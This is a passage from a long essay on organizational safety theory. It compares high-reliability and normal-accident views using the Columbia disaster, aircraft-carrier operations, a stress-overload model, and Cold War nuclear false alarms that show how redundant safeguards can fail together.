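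The managers were not solely to blame. On 24 January the assessment team reported that its analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue, though it stressed the uncertainties. Ham heard a short spoken summary, and the official minutes left out the strike. Three days later, a group of engineers told their manager that they agreed with the conclusion, although most still wanted the pictures. The managers also understood the general hazard, but wrongly thought that this particular strike was not dangerous. Austin had told Ham on 22 January that foam could do catastrophic damage, and had listed the carbon panels among the vulnerable areas.

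The strike on Columbia was a known hazard, but it is unusually good evidence about interpretation because the crew had 16 days between the strike and re-entry. Ham argued during the flight that little could be done about damage, which made pictures seem pointless, but nobody had tested that belief. After the accident, NASA estimated that the crew's supplies could have lasted until 15 February, and that Atlantis might have reached them a few days before then if managers had recognized the damage early in the flight. The rescue would have been risky and might have failed. Still, *H* was long enough that early detection could have helped, unlike in Perrow's tightly coupled accidents, but the delay in recognizing the danger used up all the available time.

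### Experiments on near misses

Experiments can isolate the effect of a harmless outcome on how careful people are, which accident histories cannot easily show because so much else is happening at the same time. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, studied near misses in which chance helped to avert a failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, and both clearly differently from the one whose mission failed, so they were mostly judging the outcome, even though luck had produced it.

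In a second set of studies, people made a risky choice themselves. Everyone received data on the chance of failure, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these participants had sensibly revised the odds. They concluded that participants felt safer about the same odds and had not necessarily changed their estimate.

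The effect depends on how people describe the event to themselves. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling, with participants whose real experience of such hazards varied. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated later danger and took fewer precautions, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. After the 1988 Atlantis flight, NASA could have said either that the shuttle survived the loss of a tile or that it survived because the tile happened to cover a metal plate.

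These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the shuttle histories, because the researchers controlled what people knew. But the experiments mostly tested individuals making hypothetical choices. Engineers at NASA had weeks to think, colleagues to argue with and formal reviews, any of which might weaken or strengthen the effect.

### Does the theory explain only in hindsight?

High-reliability theorists respond that Challenger and Columbia both show what happens when an organization lacks mindful organizing. In the third edition of their book, Weick and Sutcliffe write that people can handle a disruption by normalizing it as familiar or by "anomalizing" it, which means making it stand out as strange. On this view, mindful organizing is the remedy for the normalization that Vaughan described.

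Weick and Sutcliffe explain the collapse of the American bank Washington Mutual in 2008 in the same way. In 2003, its compliance staff sampled 270 loans from its subprime lending business and found critical errors in 40 percent of them. A chief risk officer tried to limit loans made without proof of income, failed and resigned. When his successor warned that the regulator was about to downgrade the bank, the chief executive replied that he did not like bad news and walked out. Weick and Sutcliffe conclude that the bank had not followed their five principles, and that following them might have reduced some of its problems. That is plausible, but they selected the warnings after the bank had failed.

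The reply could make the theory unfalsifiable. If a good safety record shows that an organization is mindful, and an accident shows that it was not mindful enough, no event could count against the theory. Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's theory has the same problem. A plane crash seems to support Perrow, while a fall in the number of crashes seems to support his opponents. They add that readers can take the close calls with nuclear weapons that Sagan describes as proof of either luck or robust defenses.

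The charge holds for explanations of single accidents, but not for the theory as a whole. According to the theory, organizations that follow these five practices have fewer accidents than similar organizations that do not. This is an ordinary causal claim that could be false. To test it, someone has to judge how mindful an organization is without knowing whether it will have an accident.

NASA in 2002 shows how hard that judgment would be. An outside observer would have found formal readiness reviews, a system for tracking anomalies, a team studying launch film and posters urging staff to speak up about safety. NASA had also grounded shuttles, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and other problems with an obvious link to losing a mission. But expert panels in 1990 and 1999 had criticized the agency for treating an experimental vehicle as a routine one. NASA was alert to some problems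 and complacent about foam. An observer might well have rated its overall mindfulness as high, but any overall rating would have been little help in predicting how it would interpret a foam strike.

The most direct test would rate many organizations and then wait for accidents, but serious accidents are rare. Suppose that ordinary organizations have a one percent chance of an accident each year, and that mindful organizing halves that chance. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 4,700 years of operation in each group, such as 100 organizations watched for 47 years, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

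Researchers could get an answer sooner by collecting old warnings, memos and meeting minutes from projects that ended in accidents and from similar projects that did not. They could remove anything that reveals the outcome and ask independent raters to score the practices. If the raters could not tell the two groups apart, hindsight would probably account for much of the theory's apparent success. The comparison would also show how often alarming paperwork is not followed by an accident, which neither Turner's inquiries nor the Columbia investigation could show. But the two sets of records would have to be similarly complete, since investigators collect far more documents after a disaster.

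Another approach is to plant realistic anomalies in simulators or exercises and measure how long staff take to recognize the dangerous ones. High-reliability theory predicts that teams with higher mindfulness scores, measured beforehand, will recognize them sooner without raising many more false alarms. If they do not, the theory's defenders cannot blame a lapse in mindfulness that they discovered only afterwards. Only the researchers would know about the planted faults, so the exercise could test how staff interpret surprises. It would reveal less about the pressures of a real launch, where taking a warning seriously can delay the whole program.

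## Containing a failure before it spreads

Staff who recognize a danger in time still have to stop it from spreading. The last two practices of mindful organizing address this step. Commitment to resilience concerns the skills and spare capacity staff can draw on when something goes wrong, and deference to expertise concerns who decides how to use them.

### Spare capacity and improvisation

Wildavsky used "resilience" to mean coping with dangers after they appear. Weick and Sutcliffe use the word more broadly, to include keeping errors small, working around them so the system keeps running, and recovering afterwards. On their account, people in a high-reliability organization still make errors, but the errors do not disable it.

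An organization can't write a specific procedure for a failure it didn't foresee, but it can train people to know the technology and one another well enough to combine parts of old responses into a new one. A wider repertoire gives them more to combine. They also imagine worst cases and run drills for them. Weick and Sutcliffe cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who suggests that the best fire commanders mentally rehearse possible lines of attack. Weick and colleagues add that people from different parts of an organization may form a network to deal with a problem and disband once it has passed.

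Improvising requires people who are not already fully occupied. An aircraft carrier has no room for a second crew, but Rochlin and colleagues found that the Navy provided spare capacity in two other ways. In the first, which they call "stressing the survivor", each unit normally works below its limit so that it can absorb the tasks of a unit that fails. In the second, people with other jobs learn a task well enough to take it over in an emergency. The Navy relied mostly on the second method, which takes up little space but requires more of each person. The carrier had only one center for directing combat, for example, but someone aboard or elsewhere in the battle group could take over each of its tasks.

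This kind of capacity is easy to cut because it consists largely of training. The Navy shortened one carrier's preparation for deployment by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a difficult mid-ocean exercise. The crew succeeded, but the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

Carrier crews were good at catching one kind of error, a wrong setting on the gear that stops landing aircraft. For each landing, separate teams set the gear's four engines to match the aircraft's weight and speed, while up to a dozen people around the ship listened for a wrong setting. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced staff estimated six or seven serious errors across the fleet in twenty years.

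This is an impressive record, but the Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so we cannot tell how much of the record came from catching errors and how much from making few of them. A wrong setting was also a well-known hazard, so the figures provide little evidence about failures that nobody had foreseen.

### Decisions that move to the expert

On aircraft carriers, an unusual decision passes from person to person until it reaches someone with the relevant knowledge. That person may not be the one with the longest service, because, as Weick and Sutcliffe point out, someone can repeat the same experience for years and learn little from it. They argue that rigid hierarchies, by contrast, are vulnerable because errors at the top combine with errors lower down, making the resulting problem larger and harder to understand.

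Deference to experts can go too far. Weick and Sutcliffe raise the remote possibility that Paul Gleason's reputation at Cerro Grande made others less watchful, because they assumed he would see anything that mattered. A more basic problem is that there may be no expert on an unforeseen failure. Several people may each hold part of the explanation, as Turner found in his accident inquiries, and combining what they know takes time.

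### Perrow's dilemma of control

Perrow doubted that an organization could combine the central control needed for tight coupling with the local discretion needed for complexity. Under tight coupling, staff must respond immediately and in coordination with each other, with no time to consult or experiment. Leaders therefore have to choose the responses in advance, and staff have to carry them out exactly.

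In a complex system, failures can interact in ways that leaders never considered, so the response they prescribed may be the wrong one. The operators nearest the trouble need freedom to investigate, try something and change their minds.

The operators of a nuclear plant would have to obey instantly and think for themselves at the same time, whereas a dam can run on central control and a university on local discretion. At Three Mile Island, the operators made the accident worse by following their training. But giving operators more freedom is not a general solution. Leveson and colleagues point out that operators who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents but have frequently caused them, and that usually only hindsight shows when ignoring a procedure was wise.

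### The answer from the flight deck

HRO researchers replied that carriers have both kinds of control because they change who is in charge as the work changes. Rochlin and colleagues expected to find a ship run by formal orders and salutes, and they often did, but not during flight operations. Officers planned the next day's flying by arguing in person and over the telephone. Each resisted demands that would compromise the safety of their own unit, and a superior settled the matter only in the rare case of deadlock. One senior officer compared these arrangements to overlays placed on the formal organization for different tasks. An officer might change roles many times in a day.

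Authority also shifts with the pace of work. When aircraft are landing in quick succession, decisions move to the people on deck who can see what is happening. La Porte described this pattern again in a 1991 article with Paula Consolini. The rules allow even the lowest-ranking sailor to abort a landing, because events on deck move too fast for a chain of command.

Formal rank still mattered. Rochlin and colleagues thought it made the informal arrangements possible, since everyone's position was settled and officers had little to gain from hoarding information or undermining one another. The Navy also set the standard tasks centrally and trained everyone in them. Sailors made many of the immediate decisions themselves, within limits their superiors had set.

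This answers part of Perrow's dilemma by showing that an organization can be centralized at one time and decentralized at another. But Perrow was worried about emergencies that require both at once, when a failure is both fast and baffling. The sailor who aborts a landing seems to handle such an emergency by acting instantly on local judgment, perhaps before anyone understands the situation.

### Why stopping is a special case

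Leveson and colleagues object that this example works for a reason that does not apply to most decisions. Sailors on the deck can abort a landing, but they cannot order one to go ahead against their superiors' judgment. Aborting moves the aircraft into a safe state, a condition in which the hazard, here a crash on the deck, cannot occur. The sailor does not need to know what the rest of the ship is doing, because carriers usually operate where there is little other traffic.

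A known safe state is especially valuable against unforeseen failures. A sailor who calls for an abort does not need to diagnose the problem, because the same response works whether the cause is a loose tool, a jammed cable or something that has never happened before. A mistaken abort usually wastes only some time and fuel.

Leveson and colleagues contrast this with a busy airport. A pilot who sees danger on the runway can break off the landing and climb away, which is clearly right for that landing. But in some near misses, a pilot who did so came too close to an aircraft taking off on a perpendicular runway. Neither the pilot nor an individual controller knew enough about the whole airport to avoid this. Leveson and colleagues still want pilots to be able to break off a landing, but they think the airport has to make that safe through different procedures, new runways or less traffic.

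In some emergencies, no available action is safe. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, discuss the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting gunboats in the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988 when an unidentified aircraft approached. The crew had seven minutes to decide whether to shoot, which could kill civilians, or wait, which could expose the ship to attack. They shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, and killed all 290 people on board. A rule allowing any sailor to call a halt would have been much harder to justify there than on a carrier deck, because a halt might also have been fatal.

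Leveson and colleagues also doubt that carriers ever faced Perrow's dilemma in full. They argue that the operation was fairly loosely coupled because crews had many ways to delay or divert aircraft, particularly in peacetime, when the high-reliability researchers visited. That seems right for aircraft in the air, but less so for the deck. Rochlin and colleagues report that badly parked aircraft can "lock" a deck so that nothing can move. One of the researchers tried parking aircraft on the ship's planning model and locked it so thoroughly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard.

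Under this objection, local authority is still useful, but its role is narrower. A sailor can safely stop a landing only if someone has already worked out under what conditions stopping is safe, and for how long. An aborted landing, for instance, protects the pilot only while the fuel lasts. This kind of anticipation requires knowing what harm to avoid and checking that stopping does not create another hazard, but it does not require a list of everything that could go wrong on the deck.

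### The time condition

The condition for successful early detection was *D* + *C* < *H*. Since the detection delay *D* covers both noticing a sign and interpreting it, the condition can be written as

time to notice + time to interpret + time to respond < time to harm.

If staff spend all the available time debating what a warning means, even a quick response will come too late. Putting the system into a safe state helps because it can shorten the response and often delays harm while people work out what is wrong.

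A constructed example shows how much depends on the time available. Take a plant whose staff need two hours on average to detect a failure, including the time to interpret it. Assume that detection times follow an exponential distribution, which means that a failure still undetected after any number of hours has the same chance of detection in the next hour as it had at the start. The response then always takes one hour. If harm occurs *H* hours after the failure begins, staff must detect it within *H* − 1 hours. For *H* of at least one hour, the chance that they contain it is

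1 − e^(−(*H* − 1)/2).

Suppose staff are equally likely to notice a failure at any moment, take two hours on average to notice it, and then need one hour to contain it. If the failure takes seven hours to cause harm, the chance of containing it in time is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95 percent. If it takes two hours, the chance falls to 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent, even though the staff are equally alert. If it takes an hour or less, they can't contain it in time.

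The table gives the same calculation for other times, along with two variations. In one, staff detect failures twice as fast on average. In the other, they spend an extra hour discussing each failure before they respond.

| Hours until harm | Original plant | Detection twice as fast | Extra hour of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 63% | 0% |
| 4 | 78% | 95% | 63% |
| 7 | 95% | 99.8% | 92% |
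| 10 | 99% | 99.99% | 98% |

An hour of discussion only slightly reduces the chance of success when harm is ten hours away, but eliminates it when harm is two hours away. Perrow's tightly coupled systems are like the top row, where designers can probably do more by slowing the failure than managers can by asking staff to be more alert. In that row, one more hour before harm raises the staff's chance of success from 39 to 63 percent, as much as doubling their speed of detection would.

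Even a 95 percent chance of containing each failure may be too low if failures are common. With 20 independent failures that each take seven hours to cause harm, the chance that at least one is not contained in time is about 64 percent.

The exponential assumption may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Many failures become easier to notice as they grow, which would improve the odds of containing them. But staff may never recognize a failure they have explained away, as happened with the foam strike on Columbia. If they permanently dismiss one failure in ten, they can contain at most 90 percent, however long the harm takes to occur. With seven hours available, they would contain about 86 percent instead of 95.

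### When problems pile up

The example also treats each failure separately and assumes that every response takes an hour. In practice, several problems can arise at once and need the same people. Rudolph and Repenning built a mathematical model of this, starting from Karl Weick's analysis of the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The crew of the KLM plane faced a diversion, limits on their working hours, narrow runways, drifting cloud and garbled messages from the control tower. None of these was especially novel, but Weick argued that together they raised the crew's stress and narrowed their attention until the captain took off without clearance.

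The model's basic unit is an interruption, an unanticipated outside event that stops people from completing a task, plan or train of thought. It covers only interruptions that people already know how to handle and must resolve to survive. A difficult interruption counts as several units, because it takes more mental steps. The main variables are:

- *Interruption arrival rate*: how many new interruptions come in each minute.
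- *Interruptions pending*: the backlog of unresolved interruptions.
- *Desired resolution time*: how quickly people want to clear the backlog, set at one minute for the KLM crew.
- *Normal resolution rate*: how many interruptions people ordinarily resolve, set at ten a minute.
- *Stress*: the rate needed to clear the backlog in the desired time, divided by the normal rate.
- *Net resolution rate*: how many interruptions people actually resolve correctly each minute. An interruption that someone handles wrongly stays in the backlog.

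The backlog grows at the arrival rate minus the net resolution rate. With these settings, a backlog of 20 interruptions requires a rate of 20 a minute, twice the normal rate, so stress is 2.

The crucial assumption is that performance rises with stress up to a point and then falls, a relation known as the Yerkes-Dodson law. When stress is low, a growing backlog of interruptions makes people work faster, which brings the backlog back down. Past the peak, more stress makes them resolve fewer interruptions, so growth in the backlog can cause further growth.

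When interruptions arrive at any moderate rate, there are two levels of stress at which people resolve them exactly as fast as they arrive. The lower level is stable, because a slightly larger backlog makes people speed up until they have cleared the excess. The higher level is a tipping point. People can recover from stress just below it because they still resolve interruptions faster than new ones arrive. Once stress rises above it, they fall behind, and the growing backlog adds to their stress and slows them further.

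Rudolph and Repenning's main result is that a small, temporary difference in workload can determine whether a system recovers fully or collapses. They simulated a system in balance and raised the arrival rate for one minute. The system returned to normal after a 100 percent increase. After a 120 percent increase, the resolution rate rose briefly, then fell as interruptions and stress kept building. By about the seventh minute it had dropped below the arrival rate, and the backlog grew out of control. The larger surge added only about 12 seconds' worth of normal arrivals more than the smaller one.

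Uneven arrivals are dangerous for the same reason. In two further simulations, arrivals averaged ten a minute, with a standard deviation of one in the first and two in the second. The first system survived. The second ran for more than fifty minutes before a cluster of arrivals pushed it past the tipping point, and it collapsed within a few minutes. Rudolph and Repenning then ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variability and found that average survival time fell exponentially as variability rose. Even at the lowest level, survival times ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes, so a system that had run smoothly for a long time could still collapse after a chance cluster of arrivals.

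In the model, spare capacity keeps the tipping point far away. When the usual workload is low relative to what people can handle, only a very large surge will reach that point, but as the workload approaches their maximum, the slightest disturbance is enough. Stressing the survivor is therefore risky, because handing a failed unit's tasks to its neighbors brings them closer to their own tipping points. More staff and better ways of grouping or filtering problems move the tipping point further away, but Rudolph and Repenning argue that it remains as long as enough stress eventually lowers performance.

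How far to trust the model depends mostly on that assumption. The Yerkes-Dodson law came from experiments with mice and electric shocks, and critics dispute whether it applies as widely as people claim. Rudolph and Repenning reply that the evidence is better for urgent tasks lasting minutes or a few hours, which are the ones they model. They built the model from case studies and psychological research and did not fit it to records of real emergencies. The simulations therefore show how a collapse could happen, but the figures of 100 and 120 percent are not a sound basis for staffing decisions.

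### When to improvise and when to follow the rules

The model suggests why an unforeseen failure is worse in an organization that is already busy. HRO theory recommends stepping back, questioning assumptions and devising a new response. While people do this, they resolve fewer of their other problems, which may push them past the tipping point if they are already close to it. But the model leaves out novel problems, so it does not show how well people contain them.

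For this reason, Rudolph and Repenning think that obeying a simple rule without question is sometimes the best protection. Teams climbing Everest often set a time at which everyone must turn back, whether or not they have reached the summit. Climbers can debate the rule at base camp, but near the top the lack of oxygen impairs their judgment, so they should follow it without discussion. Someone with time to think has already decided that turning back is the safe choice, much as the Navy has already decided that aborting a landing is the safe choice for a sailor.

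Rudolph and Repenning also reinterpret a night of carrier operations that Weick and Roberts had described as a breakdown in how the crew communicated and adjusted to one another. Five aircraft were approaching to land, three of them with mechanical trouble, and others were waiting to take off. The crew eventually sent the aircraft with the worst problems to an airfield on land, but it ran out of fuel on the way. Both pilots ejected unhurt, and the Navy lost a plane worth at least $38 million. The remaining aircraft landed without incident. Rudolph and Repenning suggest that sending the plane away may have prevented something worse by giving the overloaded crew one less problem. This is plausible, but nobody can know what would have happened if the plane had stayed.

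People can sometimes rethink a problem quickly enough to do so under pressure. Medical trainees new to emergencies often settle too soon on one explanation for a patient's symptoms. In preliminary observations that Rudolph and Repenning report, instructors required trainees to think aloud and ask others to help list four or five symptoms and hypotheses. This often led them to a better solution in less than two minutes. Taking two minutes would be worthwhile for a patient with ten minutes to live, but it would have taken more than a quarter of the seven minutes the *Vincennes* crew had.

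Managers would also need to know when a team is approaching its limit, which is difficult because performance improves just before it declines. Rudolph and Repenning propose watching the backlog and the resolution rate together. If both rise, the team is still compensating for the extra work. If the backlog keeps rising while the resolution rate starts to fall, the team has passed its peak and may be close to collapse. They offer this as a pattern for researchers to test. In their simulations, it left only a few minutes to act.

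## False alarms and failed backups in US nuclear forces

Staff notice and contain failures with the help of alarms, backup systems and colleagues who check their work. High-reliability theorists mostly treat these as protection, but Scott Sagan argued that they can also cause accidents. He looked for evidence in organizations where an accident could be disastrous. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines whether the safety record of US nuclear weapons was as good as it looked, and whether good organization explains it.

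### A hard test for the pessimists

Sagan began with what the two sides believed. *High reliability organizations*, a post about the debate on the blog Understanding Society, quotes his summary of the optimists' view that well-designed and well-managed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". It also lists the conditions he found in their work, which include the practices already described, leaders who give safety a high priority, and backups for parts that fail.

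US nuclear forces appeared to meet these conditions unusually well. They had large budgets, military discipline and leaders with strong reasons to put safety first, and Leveson and colleagues later cited their accident record against Perrow. They were therefore a hard test for Perrow's pessimistic theory, because serious close calls there would support it more strongly than accidents in a careless industry would.

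Sagan searched formerly classified archives, requested documents under the Freedom of Information Act and interviewed people who had been on duty. One of the clearest disagreements he tested was about redundancy, the use of several safeguards where one might do. *A Limit to Safety*, Borrie's paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reproduces Sagan's comparison of the two theories. In high-reliability theory, duplication and overlap can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. In Perrow's theory, redundancy often causes accidents, because it makes a system more complex and harder to understand, and because people who trust their backups take more risks.

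### Volk Field and Moorestown, October 1962

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an Air Force site in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. This automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the region. According to a list of incidents from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, the alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was wired wrongly, and crews there heard the klaxon that ordered their F-106 interceptors to take off. The list follows Sagan's book where accounts differ.

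Each F-106 carried a nuclear missile for use against Soviet bombers, and a single pilot controlled it. The pilots knew that the Air Force held no practice alerts at that level of readiness, so they believed war had begun. The intruder at Duluth was in fact a bear. Sagan told the news site Racket, in *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), that a commander at Volk Field called Duluth for confirmation and learned of the mistake. The aircraft were already starting down the runway, but someone drove a car from the command center with its lights flashing and stopped them.

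The telephone call exposed the error and the car stopped the takeoff. Both had to happen in about the time a fighter takes to taxi. MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* notes that some details are still unclear because the story rests on pilots' memories and declassified Air Force documents. If the account is broadly right, two sensible precautions made the wiring fault more dangerous. The link between bases was meant to warn all of them about sabotage at one, but it also carried the alarm to Volk Field. The ban on practice alerts presumably kept pilots from confusing a drill with an attack, but it also removed the most obvious innocent explanation for the klaxon.

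Three days later, just before 9:00 a.m. on 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for an attack. They sent their report by voice line to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that warned of attacks, and all of NORAD went on alert.

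Two safeguards that should have caught the mistake were unavailable. Other radars with overlapping coverage could have shown that Moorestown was wrong, but they were not operating. The facility that normally told the radar sites when satellites would pass had been assigned other work during the crisis. NORAD discovered the error when 9:02 passed without an explosion near Tampa. The operators then reported what had happened.

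This check took only a few minutes, but it would have been useless in a real attack because it worked by waiting for the missile to land. The harm from a false alarm is a mistaken attack on someone else, so in the condition *D* + *C* < *H*, the available time *H* ends when someone takes a step that cannot be undone. That may be well before the predicted impact. The Moorestown false alarm ended safely because nobody took such a step while the check was under way.

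The same thing nearly happened again that evening. An additional radar at Laredo, Texas, had just entered service to improve coverage. At 5:26 p.m. it produced a false alarm when its operators mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD could not tell that the report came from Laredo and attributed it to the more reliable station at Moorestown, which made the warning more believable. Moorestown's staff did not correct the mistake, and NORAD discounted the warning only after it received no report of an impact.

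### The bomber near Thule

On the night of 24 November 1961, the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, lost contact with the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), with the US missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, and with two similar stations. SAC had several supposedly independent lines, including commercial telephone circuits, so their simultaneous failure suggested an attack. In response, SAC's bomber crews across the country started their engines.

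All the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. This was a common-cause failure, in which one shared fault disables safeguards believed to be separate. SAC resolved the alarm when the crew of a B-52 bomber already flying near Thule radioed the station there and reported that it was intact. The crew could do this because the bomber's radio did not depend on the relay station.

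By 1968, NORAD could learn of an attack on Thule through a direct radio link, a second radio link relayed by a B-52, or a "bomb alarm" whose sensors would send a signal when they detected a nuclear flash, before the blast destroyed them. On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out aboard the B-52. PS Audio's *Command and Control*, a blog post about a history of nuclear accidents, traces the fire to rubber cushions that blocked a heating vent. The crew bailed out before anyone could inform SAC headquarters. The empty bomber flew over the base and crashed on the ice about seven miles away, where its fuel and the conventional explosives in its nuclear bombs exploded.

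The bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion, but according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list, their designers could not have guaranteed that at the time. If one had, the bomb alarm would have signaled a nuclear blast and both radio links might have gone dead. These are the signals that the three safeguards were expected to give in a Soviet attack. The president had approved a map of flight routes that showed no bombers near Thule, so officials in Washington would have had little reason to suspect an accident.

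The bomber that had ended one false alarm in 1961 could have caused a much worse one in this accident. No false alarm followed, so there was no detection time to measure. The radio links and the bomb alarm were meant to distinguish an accident from an attack, but in this case they might all have wrongly indicated an attack. NORAD probably avoided that situation because of how the explosives happened to go off.

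The bomb alarm had already failed in this way. During a power failure across the northeastern United States in November 1965, its displays should have turned yellow to show lost contact, but circuit errors turned the displays for two cities red, the signal for a nuclear explosion. The center responsible for emergency planning went on full alert, though the military apparently did not.

### The test data of November 1979

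By the late 1970s, satellites and radars around the world fed data to computers at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD passed its warnings to three other command posts: SAC's headquarters, the Pentagon's command center and an alternate center in Maryland. At 8:50 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at all four posts showed a massive Soviet attack. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the attack shown involved 1,400 missiles.

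According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, the pattern resembled an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, and its appearance at four command posts made a local fault seem unlikely. But all four were showing the same false data. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

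NORAD was testing software on one of its warning computers with a simulated attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander wrote afterwards that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, and NORAD could not reproduce it. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion.

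Keeping tests away from live operations should have prevented the error. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, reports in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the Air Force later spent $16 million on a separate test facility. In other testimony, GAO found that the Air Force had accepted the deficient computer system in September 1979, two months before the alarm. Sagan's test case is therefore a little less hard than it looks, because safety did not always get the money or priority that outsiders assumed.

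NORAD's staff caught the error by comparing the alert with the original sensor data. The radar stations they contacted had seen no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists says this took six minutes, while the National Security Archive's later posting says eight. NORAD officers told a senator that they had suspected a false alarm almost from the start. Defense officials told reporters that staff had been skeptical of the alert, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). But another senator, Charles Percy, who happened to be at NORAD that morning, reportedly described absolute panic.

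### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next false attack warning came from a device for testing the warning lines. NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts so that any line failure would be noticed at once. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In June 1980, a chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began to replace some of the zeros with 2s.

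*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes a false alarm on 3 June. At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. NORAD's screens were clear because its staff had no display of what they were sending out.

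SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, because he had instructions to alert them on any indication of an attack. SAC's screens then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. Soon the screens showed a launch of land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines.

Within minutes, all four command posts had concluded that the data were false because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. The sensors that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD's computers, so staff elsewhere could compare the two sets of data.

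Ending the alarm caused a further reaction. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. A routine step in such a conference was preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for takeoff. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and the National Security Archive's records show that it stayed in the air for several hours.

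Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The Archive calls a minor false alert on 28 May a harbinger of the two in June. Investigators blamed the 46-cent chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests.

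Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, described a false warning of a Soviet attack. In his account, a military assistant, William Odom, woke National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at 3:00 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

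The Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, but that alarm occurred in the morning. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of the calls much better. The figure of 2,200 would also fit a chip that turned zeros into 2s. However, Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which fits the November date. If the June date is right, the command posts recognized the error within minutes, but the president's closest adviser on nuclear war spent some of that time preparing to recommend a counterattack.

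### Why backups fail together

The warning lines of 1961, the links at Thule and the four screens of 1979 all looked like independent evidence. Sagan generalized from such cases in the abstract of a conference talk, *Limits of safety* (1995), arguing that adding safety devices to a very complex organization often produces hidden common-cause failures.

Suppose that a system has two safeguards and that each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

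1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as the failure of a relay station they both use. The shared cause occurs 0.05 × 1/1,000 of the time, or 50 times in a million. The other 95 percent of failures are still independent and coincide (0.95/1,000)² of the time, or about 0.9 times in a million. The two safeguards therefore fail together about 51 times in a million, roughly 50 times as often as in the first calculation.

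Adding a third safeguard barely helps if the shared cause disables it too. The table shows how many times in a million all the safeguards fail together when they are needed.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards | Three safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

The third safeguard makes a joint failure a thousand times rarer if the safeguards have no common cause of failure, but it prevents only about one joint failure in 51 if 5 percent of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause. To reduce the risk further, an engineer has to find that cause, which is much harder than buying another backup because it is often something nobody considered part of the safeguards.

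The figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the true share for nuclear forces, and it probably varies with circumstances. A crisis can weaken several safeguards at once, as in October 1962, when the satellite-tracking facility was busy with other work and the Air Force rushed new radars into service before their coverage overlapped.

An accident with a nuclear weapon can test all its safeguards at once. Borrie describes a B-52 that dropped two four-megaton bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. One began its detonation sequence, and every safety device failed except a low-voltage switch, which prevented the explosion. A supporter of redundancy can fairly argue that the switch was one of the backups, and that the bomb would have exploded with fewer of them. Common causes of failure make additional safeguards less valuable, but usually not worthless.

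### More detectors and more false alarms

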